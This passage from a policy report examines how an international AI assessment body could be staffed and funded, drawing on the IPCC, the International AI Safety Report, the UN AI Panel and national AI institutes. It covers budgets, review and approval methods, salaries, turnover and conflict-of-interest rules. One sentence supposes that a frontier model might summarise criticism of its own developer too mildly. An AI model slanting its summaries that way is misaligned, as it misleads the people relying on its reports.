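| Authors' time | 6.6 to 19.9 | 664 authors, 300 to 900 hours each over three years, CHF 100 an hour |
| Total | 18 to 35 | Excludes reviewers, premises, meeting venues and most data-centre costs |

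On this estimate, the trust fund covers between a quarter and two-fifths of the cost. Authors' time may be the largest item, which is a problem for applying the model to AI. Climate researchers do this work partly because universities value IPCC authorship, and they do it only once per assessment. An annual AI report would need researchers to volunteer similar work every year. A smaller group could keep the total down, but each member would have to do more. If 40 experts each gave 300 hours a year, they would provide 12,000 hours, the equivalent of seven full-time staff. That could be enough for an annual report with good support, but not for frequent updates as well.

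The IPCC's schedule also gives authors time to fit the work around their jobs. An AI body that needs a brief within a month can't expect professors to cancel their teaching. For urgent work like this, it would have to employ people itself or pay their universities to release them.

### What the 2010 review changed

The IPCC's small central staff has caused problems before. In 2010, after critics found errors in the fourth assessment, including a false claim about how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The Council found that the IPCC's management had changed little since 1988, although its assessments had become much larger and more controversial. Governments usually met only once or twice a year, and nobody had clear authority to act for the IPCC between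 those meetings.

The Council recommended that the IPCC set up an executive committee with some members from outside climate science, appoint an executive director to run the secretariat, adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and improve how it handles errors. The IPCC adopted a policy, introduced a procedure for correcting errors and set up a committee, but it chose the committee's members from its own leadership. It also kept a Secretary at the head of the secretariat instead of appointing an executive director.

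These reforms are still in use. The executive committee met four times between October 2025 and mid-March 2026, and the secretariat registered four claims of error. Staffing has changed more slowly. Governments asked for a long-term personnel plan at their sixtieth session, in January 2024, and two years later the secretariat hired consultants to write it. Meanwhile, it kept a junior professional post vacant to save money.

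An AI body would need this authority between meetings from the start. When a developer withdraws a result or somebody finds a fault in a widely used test, the body may have to correct a published finding within days. If the correction had to wait for a full session, several new models could come out before the error was fixed. The body should decide in advance who can issue a correction and which corrections need the agreement of all the experts.

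### Who runs the climate models

The IPCC's 2026 budget includes CHF 13,128 for IT infrastructure, which covers web hosting, protection against attacks on the website and software upgrades. That would hardly pay an engineer for a month, yet the IPCC's reports depend on some of the most demanding computer simulations in science.

The IPCC can spend so little because national research centres and universities build the climate models and run them on their own supercomputers. They coordinate through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995 under the World Climate Research Programme. They agree on a set of experiments, such as simulating how the climate responds when carbon dioxide rises at a fixed rate. Each centre runs the experiments with its own model and publishes the results in a common format. Other scientists then compare the models with one another and with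 measurements of the real climate, and IPCC authors assess the resulting papers.

This arrangement saves the authors a great deal of work. They do not have to ask whether one model appears more sensitive to carbon dioxide only because its developers gave it an easier test. They can also see where the models disagree, and other researchers can download the data and check the results. The money comes from national research budgets, which would fund much of this modelling even if the IPCC did not exist.

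Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI models. Evaluators run their own tests, and no agreement requires every developer to run the same tests under the same conditions and publish the full results. This matters because the same model can do much better with one harness than with another, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A shared protocol would at least ensure that assessors compared models on the same harness, and it could require a second run with each developer's own tools.

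Public institutes could design such a protocol and run it on every important new model. This would bring some of CMIP's advantages, but the analogy is imperfect. Researchers use climate models to study the climate, and can test them against temperatures and rainfall that the models' makers do not control. In AI, the model is itself the object of study, and its developer controls access to it. If one climate centre refuses to share its results, scientists can still learn about the climate from the others, but results from one developer's AI model are a poor substitute for results from another's.

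Another difference is that climate centres can take several years over a round of experiments, because the results remain useful long afterwards. An AI protocol would have to produce results within weeks, and its designers would have to keep renewing the tests. Anyone may see a simulation of future rainfall, but detailed results on how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. An AI version of CMIP would therefore need a confidential section, and assessors would have to rely on the few people permitted to read it.

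The IPCC's budget is a fair guide for a body that only writes reports, as long as the planner adds the labour and services that others donate. It does not show what the technical work of a checking or testing body would cost, because other organisations pay for that work in climate science. An AI body could also keep its technical budget small if national institutes provided comparable tests and shared the records. Otherwise, it would have to pay for the missing evidence or rely on what developers choose to release.

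## Staff the writing, review and agreement of the report

An AI report goes through eight steps: scoping (deciding what to cover), drafting, fact-checking, outside review, answering comments, agreement, translation and release. The two AI bodies complete all eight in a year or less, with far fewer people than the IPCC. Like the IPCC, they depend on experts employed by other institutions, and their own staff mostly organise the work.

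### Who does the work and who pays

The table shows how many contributors are listed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The numbers include one assumed nominee for each of the 32 countries and organisations on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

| Work | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
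|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1 chair, 2 advisers | 2 of the 40 members |
| Writing | 2 lead writers, 3 chapter leads, 4 core writers, 24 others | 40 members, 3 drafters |
| Scientific advice | 24 senior advisers | None listed |
| Government-nominated advice | 32 nominees | None |
| Rapporteurs, who normally record discussions | None listed | 9 |
| Organisation, fundraising, communications | 14 | 9 |
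| Total | 106 | 61 |

The UK AI Security Institute employs nine of the Safety Report's 14 secretariat staff, and Mila employs the other five. Most of the writers work for universities or non-profit organisations. The list of contributors does not show who paid for their time, but Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, worked independently and had no employer to pay him. The project therefore probably paid at least some of its writers.

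Britain promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The promise covers staff but not a budget for writers. Bengio was initially appointed chair only through 2025, though he also led the 2026 edition. No government appears to have publicly committed money to a third edition.

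Members of the UN Panel are unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. Their employers pay for any working hours they give, and four of the 40 work mainly for American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations. CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel* reports that the European Union offered to pay the experts it sought for its own panel. It wanted 60 of them for renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). If the UN paid its 40 members for a tenth of their time, at the IPCC's average of CHF 170,000 for a full-time post, it would spend CHF 680,000 a year.

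The Panel's secretariat had 21 named staff. Nine came from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and three from the United Nations University. The other nine were rapporteurs from other UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to leave the job to the digital office and wanted to draw on expertise across the UN. They got some of that wider expertise, but the digital office still handled coordination, fundraising and communications.

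Many of these people probably also had other duties. If the drafters worked full time on the report, the digital office's staff half time and the rapporteurs one day a week, the secretariat amounted to about nine full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work for a year). Governments had told the UN to provide this support within existing resources, but the secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money or services that the Panel could not have done its job without. Outside money also brings problems, and Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported links between the Panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

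### Scoping and drafting

The chair decides what the Safety Report covers, after hearing from the government nominees. Two advisers were appointed for the planning phase of the 2026 edition, which lasted from February to July 2025 and left about six months for writing and review. The team used the consultation to narrow the scope, which reduces the work at every later step, so a long planning phase can be worthwhile even for an annual report.

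The UN Panel had four months and a mandate that the General Assembly had already fixed, so it had no time for this. According to the UN transcript of the launch, Ressa said that the Panel's members wrote the report in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May. The report was therefore published only about a month after its last evidence, whereas the earlier estimate assumed a three-month gap for an annual report.

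The 2026 Safety Report has 16 sections and 33 writers, or about two for each section. The UN Panel had three professional drafters for seven domains. They answered to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters, so a UN manager could set their deadlines but not tell them what to write. This is a sensible rule for any body that borrows staff. Mila reports that several members of its community, who were outside the Panel's secretariat, also contributed to the Panel's report.

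The Safety Report's team published two interim updates while preparing the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' (2025) *First Key Update*, published in October, covered capabilities, and their *Second Key Update*, published in November, covered safeguards. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the team had argued that AI was moving too fast for one report a year. Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both updates and the full report. At least ten other writers on the first update and 11 on the second also worked on the 2026 edition. An update therefore takes time from people who are already writing the next report, although they can reuse much of the text.

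### Fact-checking, review and comments

The UN Panel's report has 386 references. If a checker needs 20 minutes to open each source and confirm that it supports the claim, one round of checking takes 129 hours, more than three weeks' work for one person. The Panel's references seem to have needed more checking than they got. The list includes the same paper on machine translation in healthcare twice, and it gives one web address for two different papers on African languages, so at least one link must be wrong. These are small mistakes, but critics look for them first, as the IPCC found in 2010. The Safety Report credits one person with checking and formatting its citations and another with copyediting.

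The Safety Report goes through two rounds of outside review. Specialists read early drafts on their own subjects, and then the government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read a consolidated draft. The 2026 edition had 175 reviewers: 32 nominees, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies, 30 civil society groups and 71 individuals. If each made 20 comments and a writer spent ten minutes answering each comment, the work would take 583 hours, about a third of one person's working year. The secretariat also has to collate the comments and coordinate the edits.

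This review is broad but not entirely independent. At least five of the civil society reviewers, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employed writers of the report. The two AI bodies could not easily review each other either. Bengio leads both, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers sit on the UN Panel, and the official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*. Few people know enough about frontier models to review such a report, and most of them are already connected to one of the two bodies.

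The UN Panel saved time at this step. It described its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation would come after publication. This was reasonable for a first report with a fixed deadline, but if a regular annual report did the same, governments would read it before reviewers had found its errors.

### Three ways to agree a text

An AI body can let governments approve its report line by line, let them comment without a veto, or leave it to its own members to agree on the text.

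| | Line-by-line approval | Comments without a veto | Agreement among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
| Time for a whole report | 5 to 7 years | About 1 year | 4 months |
| Secretariat | 17 people, plus support units | 14 people | 21 people |
| Meetings | Five days for each summary | At least two with the nominees | Three days in person, over 60 online |
| Participants' time (estimate) | 4,800 hours per session | 830 hours | 1,860 hours |
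| Who decides | All governments | The chair | The 40 members |

The IPCC estimate covers only the 120 delegates whose travel the IPCC budgets for, and assumes they work eight hours a day. The Safety Report estimate assumes that each of the 32 nominees spends 20 hours reading and attends two three-hour meetings. The UN Panel estimate assumes that all 40 members attended the plenary and that ten joined each online meeting for 90 minutes. The Panel also used these meetings to plan and draft, so agreement alone took less time than estimated. The IPCC's long cycle is due more to the size of its reports than to the approval session.

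Line-by-line approval would still be slow for an AI report. If governments needed six weeks to read the draft before a five-day session, approval would add about seven weeks, which is how long the median leading model stays on top of Epoch's index. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments rarely question the text after approving it, even in climate negotiations. But during approval, delegates can weaken or remove findings they dislike. At the launch of the UN Panel's report, Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as a reason for separating the science from the policy discussion.

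The Safety Report's rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let governments influence the text but not control it or block unwelcome findings. The chair and secretariat try to reach consensus with the nominees. If they fail, the chair decides, and nominees who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix, so readers can see which points are in dispute. These rules formally covered only the first report, but the 2026 edition follows the same basic arrangement.

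This method's weakness is that it relies on one person. Bengio is among the most respected researchers in the field, but he publicly warns that the world is not ready for a rapid acceleration of AI. A government that finds him too alarmist could dismiss a report over which he has the final say. Governments can also leave the process. The United States had a nominee in July 2025, a lawyer from the Department of Commerce, but is missing from the 2026 list.

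The UN Panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Governments could put questions to the co-chairs at the General Assembly on 19 June, less than two weeks before publication, but they could not change the text. This method is fast but can hide disagreement, a complaint that Ressa's account of the drafting supports. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and she called the result "the minimum we all agree on". She also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

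That doesn't quite match the Panel's own disclaimer. If members need not endorse every point, the report contains more than the minimum they all accept, and readers can't tell which findings some of them rejected. The Panel does identify subjects on which the evidence is weak, such as the effects of AI on the wider economy, but that doesn't show where experts who have read the same evidence disagree. Such disagreement matters a great deal for severe risks. If 35 members think a loss of control is unlikely and five think it quite likely, a government would want to know what the five think, and a sentence that all 40 can accept will probably leave that out.

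A vote would help and would take little time. If the Panel put its 20 main findings to all 40 members and each spent five minutes on a finding, the vote would take 67 hours of members' time in total. The Panel could then state in the report how many members supported each finding and give the minority's reasons in a sentence or two. Members from countries with less academic freedom might be reluctant to dissent by name, so the Panel should publish numbers rather than names. An AI body could also take comments from governments, as in the Safety Report, and let its members decide which to accept. This would give governments a hearing without making the timetable depend on them.

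### Translation and release

The British government published the first full Safety Report on 29 January 2025 and by 18 February had added translations of its executive summary into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. With the English original, these cover all six official UN languages. A body that translates only the summary can therefore avoid most of the translation delay that the IPCC has had, but officials who do not read English cannot check the evidence behind the summary.

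Summits and UN meetings largely determine release dates. The Safety Report's team presented earlier editions at the AI summits in Seoul and Paris and timed the 2026 edition for the summit in India. The UN Panel published five days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, which the UN said more than 30 of the panel's members were due to attend. At the IPCC's standard rate of CHF 4,000 a journey, sending 30 people to such an event would cost CHF 120,000.

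The next AI summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If a third edition of the Safety Report took as long as the second, its team would have had to begin planning in about June 2026 to have it ready for the summit. The team would also finish just after the UN Panel's next report, due in May. The two bodies share a leader and some experts, so they should agree on their calendars before either sets a deadline.

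### How many writers a report needs

If a body has 40 expert members who each give 10% of their time, together they supply 4 full-time equivalents (FTE), or 6,800 hours in a working year of 1,700 hours. Two full-time paid writers for each of seven subject areas supply 14 FTE, or 23,800 hours, which is three and a half times as much labour as the members supply.

The UN Panel's experience suggests that 10% of members' time is too little. At that rate, 40 members would supply about 2,270 hours over four months. On the assumptions above, meetings took 1,860 of those hours, leaving each member about ten hours for all the reading, writing and checking. Three full-time drafters would have supplied 1,700 hours in the same period, four times as many as the members had left. Either the members gave much more than a tenth of their time or the drafters wrote much of the report, and probably both.

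The Safety Report had more writers, though probably fewer than 14 FTE. If the nine lead, chapter and core writers worked half time for a year and the other 24 gave a tenth of their time, they supplied 6.9 FTE, which was apparently enough for an annual report of 220 pages and two updates. If the nine worked full time, the total would be 11.4 FTE.

Fourteen paid writers are therefore more than a report-only body needs for one annual report, unless it covers a very wide range of subjects or also promises frequent briefs. One paid writer per subject area and 40 members working 10% of full time would together supply 11 FTE. The writers would prepare drafts, check sources and answer routine comments, and the members would use their limited time to judge the evidence and settle disputes. But if a writer left mid-year, nobody would cover that subject full time, so the body should train each writer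 to stand in for another.

### What AI tools can save

AI tools could reduce some of this labour. In its preliminary report, the UN Panel cited evidence that AI-assisted screening of research papers may have cut the work by roughly 60% in some settings. If 14 writers spent a fifth of their time on screening, a saving of that size would free 1.7 FTE, or only 12% of the writing staff. Tools can also find duplicate references, group thousands of review comments by topic and produce a first translation. People can quickly check the results of all these tasks.

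Buck and colleagues argue that the work of writing an assessment is partly what makes it valuable. They divide the possible uses of AI in the IPCC into finding research, assessing it and communicating the results. A tool might summarise the literature very well, but the IPCC also exists to create an account of climate change that is both scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate. Hundreds of authors develop a shared understanding by arguing across disciplines, and governments then commit themselves to the summary by negotiating it. If software produced the same text, the authors and governments would miss the discussions that persuade them.

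This argument applies most clearly to a text that governments approve, but it also fits the UN Panel. Ressa said she was most surprised that the differences between nations were not the hardest part. Scientists who had been strangers in February looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. A government is more likely to trust those conclusions if an expert from its own region took part in the discussion and can explain them at home. An AI body should therefore not use faster drafting as a reason to cut its meetings.

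However, the value of deliberation does not justify every hour that experts now spend. Formatting references does not make a report more legitimate, and experts who spend less time on such tasks have more time to argue about the evidence. Buck and colleagues also say that even basic help with translation and writing might be transformative for authors from developing countries, so a ban on these tools could make participation less equal.

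AI would still enter the debate even if the body refused to use it. In one of Buck and colleagues' four scenarios, interest groups use AI to produce rival assessments from the same literature and claim that the official authors left things out. The body could answer such claims more easily if it recorded which papers it considered and why it gave some little weight. AI tools could help keep that record.

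The best tools for reading research are often frontier models, so the report's writers, unlike climate scientists, may rely on products made by the companies they are assessing. A model might summarise criticism of its own developer too mildly, and a busy writer might not notice. The body should use models from more than one developer, have people read every important source on safety in full, and keep confidential drafts off the companies' ordinary commercial services.

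## Recruit and keep technical experts

A body that checks or tests frontier models has to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies that build them, and it will almost certainly pay less. The UK AI Security Institute has still hired more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has stayed much smaller and lost two directors in 2026. Their experience gives a rough idea of what a technical team costs and what makes experts stay or leave.

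### Which jobs to fill

The UK's AI Security Institute hires both research scientists and research engineers. Its *Misuse Red Team* vacancy, which closed on 30 September 2026, was for a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. According to the vacancy, the scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while the engineers build the software that runs the experiments reliably and at scale.

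An international body would need both, along with specialists in the risks it examines. The table gives estimates for a possible technical staff, in full-time equivalents.

| Job | Checking body | Testing body | Sharing and part-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | 4 | 14 | Full-time, because the test harness needs constant work |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2 | 8 | Some could hold joint posts with universities |
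| Cyber-security specialists | 1 | 6 | National institutes could lend some |
| Biologists and chemists | 0.5 | 4 | Suitable for part-time work |
| Statisticians, specialists in studies with human participants | 1 | 3 | Suitable for part-time work |
| Security and computing staff | 1.5 | 5 | A host could supply computing support, but not control of secrets |
| Total | 10 | 40 | |

Specialists cannot do the work without engineers. A biologist can judge whether a model's answer would help someone grow a pathogen, but probably cannot write the software that puts thousands of questions to the model. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight jobs, including a senior software engineer for the chemistry and biology team. The institute also hires engineers to work on its own security, and in July it advertised one such job, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*.

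Testing for biological and chemical risks is the easiest work to share with other organisations. IFP, an American think tank that estimated what CAISI would need, expects other government departments to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they already have the experts. An international body could make similar arrangements with national institutes, but it should employ at least one person in each subject who can judge a partner's tests.

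IFP also argues that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so a testing organisation could hire most of its engineers early and later move them to other work. This seems optimistic because tests of frontier models quickly lose their value. A body that let its test builders go after two years would probably have to rehire them within a year.

The number of staff a body needs besides its testers depends on its mandate. IFP assumes one leader or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so 40 testers would need between four and seven. However, the UK institute has about 100 technical experts among its roughly 200 staff, according to a summary of an interview with Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist (Rosa Del Mar, 2026). Many of the others advise ministers or work with foreign governments. A testing body that also briefs governments would therefore need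 far more than seven people besides its testers.

### What the jobs pay

The UK institute offers most technical recruits salaries between £65,000 and £145,000, in five levels. Each salary consists of a base and a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base only, so a top-level post costs about £166,600 before other employment costs.

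The AI Security Institute's base salaries are close to what other public research employers pay. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a fixed-term job for a research engineer in defence and national security at £45,505 to £51,241, closing in September 2026. Its advertisement for a permanent senior data scientist, which closed in October, offered £57,000 to £62,000. The base salary at the AI Security Institute's middle level is £61,620, but the allowance adds at least £43,380.

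For CAISI, IFP estimates a cost of about $350,000 per person. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. IFP derived this ratio from the budget of CAISI's parent institute. The table applies the same ratio to the midpoint of each British salary range, converted at $1.345 to the pound.

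| Employer | Mid-career salary | Senior salary | Loaded cost (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, September 2026 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £145,000 | $266,000 and $351,000 |
| CAISI, 2025 scale | $195,200 | Above $195,200 | $350,000 and more |
| Alan Turing Institute, September and October 2026 | £45,505 to £51,241 | £57,000 to £62,000 | $117,000 and $144,000 |

In the UN system, the IPCC's secretariat posts cost an average of CHF 170,000 each, or about $213,000 at an assumed rate of $1.25 to the franc. That average includes administrators as well as senior staff and leaves out most overheads, so a UN body would pay more for an experienced tester. It would also struggle to copy the British allowance, because most UN organisations share one pay scale.

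Developers pay far more than any of these employers. Many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). Even a package of $2 million over four years is worth $500,000 a year, more than two and a half times the institute's highest salary for technical staff. Raising the pay of 40 people from $195,000 to $500,000 would cost an international body an extra $12.2 million a year, and it still could not match the largest offers. The body would do better to pay enough for experts to live comfortably in an expensive city and to compete with developers in other ways.

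### Two national institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff, according to the June 2026 version of its *About* page. It has about 200 staff in total, so it spends £330,000 per person, including grants and computing. Much of this money is secure for several years because the 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that covers three years, it will raise the annual budget by about 60%. An international body would then have to compete for experts with a much richer national institute as well as developers.

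CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan spread over two years brings its resources to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which implies that CAISI has fewer than 70 people.

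The US president asked for a 2027 CAISI budget of $27 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million for a basic service and $84 million for everything in the government's AI plan. Of that $84 million, $52 million is for the four main areas of work, enough for about 149 people at $350,000 each.

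Besides its financial troubles, CAISI lost leaders and staff in 2026. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. It then planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, the centre had a new name and an acting director, and had lost other staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

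Some good experts will work under these conditions. Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But a small organisation can lose most of its expertise when a few such people leave.

The UK institute's senior staff have also changed often. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior government job in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Irving left during 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade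 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute was looking for a research director. None of these four people went to a frontier developer. The institute kept growing, which suggests that a large staff and an assured budget can make changes of leader less damaging.

### What turnover costs

Replacing a technical expert could easily take nine months: one to advertise, two to select somebody, one for security checks, two for the recruit's notice period and three for training. These durations are assumptions, but hiring does involve these steps. The UK institute's red-team vacancy listed six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. Senior people may take longer to arrive. Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute but started in April 2024, partly because he wanted time to travel, as he wrote in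 *Reflections on AISI*.

If a quarter of a technical staff of 40 left each year, the body would lose ten people. If each took nine months to replace, it would lose 7.5 FTE of work a year, or almost a fifth of its capacity. The table shows the loss for other departure rates and replacement times.

| Share leaving each year | 6 months to replace | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (6 people) | 3 FTE | 4.5 FTE | 6 FTE |
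| 25% (10 people) | 5 FTE | 7.5 FTE | 10 FTE |
| 35% (14 people) | 7 FTE | 10.5 FTE | 14 FTE |
| 50% (20 people) | 10 FTE | 15 FTE | 20 FTE |

If ten people need eight weeks to test a model, 7.5 FTE would be enough to test about four models, more than half of the new leading models in a typical year. The body would need about 49 posts to have 40 people's work available all year.

The budget shows only part of the lost working time, because the body pays no salary while a post is empty. At $350,000 per person a year, three months of training for ten recruits would cost $875,000. A finance officer might welcome vacancies as a saving, so the body should report lost working time alongside its spending.

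The averages also don't show the effect of losing a particular person. If a checking body's only specialist in biological risk leaves, the body cannot check that subject for nine months, even if nobody else resigns. Two half-time biologists would cost about the same as one full-time biologist and make such a gap less likely.

Because some departures are predictable, the body could start recruiting before people resign by keeping a list of candidates who have already passed its technical tests. Four of the UK institute's eight openings in October 2026 invited people to express an interest, which helps to build such a list. If the list cut the time to replace someone from nine months to six, the body would recover 2.5 FTE a year, even if staff stayed no longer than they do now.

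### How to attract people and keep them

Pay supplements are the most direct method, but they often need special rules. The UK institute's red-team job was outside the government's normal pay framework for digital staff. IFP says CAISI would have to pay its team leads and senior researchers more than the ordinary federal maximum, which special rules for scientific and senior posts allow. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill would extend until 2035 the authority of CAISI's parent institute to hire critical technical experts. The UK institute's growth suggests supplements help, although the institute had other advantages. Supplements can also cause resentment. At the institute's middle level, someone on the same base salary but without the allowance would earn at least £43,000 less than a colleague who receives it.

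Some people accept lower pay because they think the work is important. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in 2026 after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. He believed AI could cause serious harm within five years. Xander Davies, a leader of the UK red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Journalists write about such people because their choices are unusual, so these examples are weak evidence of how many experts would do the same. A body that recruits mainly people who are alarmed about AI may find it harder to convince governments that its judgements are neutral.

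Access to models and computing power strongly attracts researchers because universities can rarely offer it. The UK institute promises recruits early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish and choose their own research. But it keeps much of its research private, so this freedom has limits. An international body should state in each job offer what the recruit may publish and who can block publication. If governments can suppress inconvenient results, as happened at CAISI, experts who care about their reputations have a good reason to go elsewhere.

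Many officials think of public service in AI as a "tour of duty", a few years' work before returning to industry or research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people this way and needed resources to do so. Irving spent about two years at the UK institute, then moved back to California for family reasons and started a non-profit. He remained an adviser, which is an inexpensive way for the institute to keep some of his knowledge.

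Fixed terms make departures predictable but can greatly increase their number. If a body with 40 FTE put every post on a four-year term and nobody renewed, it would lose 10 FTE each year. Three-year terms would raise the annual loss to about 13 FTE, and two-year terms to 20. Four-year terms that the body can renew once seem sensible for most jobs. The staff who maintain the test harness and protect developers' secrets should have permanent contracts, because a new team would need months to learn how the systems work.

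Secondment, in which an employer lends somebody for a fixed period, is faster than open recruitment. American agencies can lend staff to CAISI without charge, and universities can send people under a separate scheme, but IFP regards this as a stopgap. Employers can also take their people back, as Beaumont's return to GCHQ shows. Independence is a bigger problem for an international body. A secondee who expects to return to a national institute may hesitate to criticise its tests, so secondees should not review their own employer's work or make up most of any team.

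Joint appointments with universities suit statisticians and machine-learning researchers, who can keep teaching and supervising students. They cost the body less than full-time posts and give it some access to a professor's research group. But a university may take money from a developer, and a professor with two employers may not be available when a new model comes out. The contract should reserve some weeks a year for urgent work, and the body should pay the university to cover the professor's teaching during them.

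Fellowships bring in younger people and let the fellow and the body try working together before either commits. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes the Astra Fellowship, an American programme that trains researchers in AI safety, as a way to ease hiring bottlenecks. A one-year fellow might spend a quarter of the year in training, though, so counting fellows overstates the capacity they add. Fellows also need supervision. The Senate bill on CAISI would require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

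Job security may matter as much as any of these benefits. Transformer argued that a law establishing CAISI could help it attract talent, even if its funding rose only slightly. An engineer who gives up a large salary will want to know that the job will still exist in three years. An international body that depends on annual donations cannot promise this unless it keeps a reserve to cover its contracts.

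### Staff who come from developers

People who have worked for AI developers often know how these companies train models and where tests are likely to miss problems. A testing body that refused to hire them would lose some of the best candidates. However, they may own shares in their former employer, feel loyal to old colleagues or hope to return. A rival company could suspect them of treating it unfairly.

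Disclosure is the simplest safeguard. Before appointment, each candidate should list recent employers, shares, share options, consultancy work, research grants and any job offers. Staff should update the list every year and whenever something changes. The body should publish the employers and the type of interest, but not the value of each person's savings.

Disclosure is not enough when someone has a large financial stake. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. He called it an "expensive" choice. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times expected it to reach $900 billion soon. Without the effect of new shares, a $1,000 stake would have grown to $225,000 at that valuation, more than the top salary for the institute's technical staff.

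A rule that all staff must sell their shares in AI developers would deter some recruits, and employees of private companies cannot always sell when they want to. A blind trust, in which somebody else manages the investments, would not help much if it held shares in only one company. Staff who test models or decide what to publish should have to sell their shares. The body could give other work, such as computing support, to recruits who cannot sell.

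Recusal means that a person stays out of decisions in which they have an interest. Suppose ten of the 40 technical staff had recently come from five developers, two from each. If each of them avoided work on their former employer for a year, each test would lose two possible participants, which the body could manage. But a checking body has only one cyber-security specialist. If that person came from OpenAI, nobody on the staff could check OpenAI's claims about hacking, and it would have to borrow someone from a national institute.

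Recusal works less well for leaders, because they influence the whole organisation. In September 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the UK's AI minister whether recusal was enough when the chair of ARIA, a public research agency, also had a senior role at Anthropic (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). An international body could avoid this problem by barring its director and board members from any paid role with a developer.

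Departures are harder to regulate. A tester who is about to join a developer may know which questions the next test will ask or where a competitor's safeguards are weak. Staff should have to report job negotiations with a developer immediately, and the body should then end their access to confidential material on any frontier model. It could also impose a six-month waiting period before they start the new job. If five of the ten people who left each year went to developers, and the body paid them at a rate of $195,000 a year while they waited, the waiting period would cost about $490,000 a year. An unpaid waiting period would save that money but discourage applicants, especially those with families to support.

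These safeguards should apply equally to all companies. Burns's removal shows what can happen when politicians judge an expert by a former employer. Governments could nominate candidates for an international body's board, but an independent panel should select its technical staff under published rules.

### Nationality, visas and security checks

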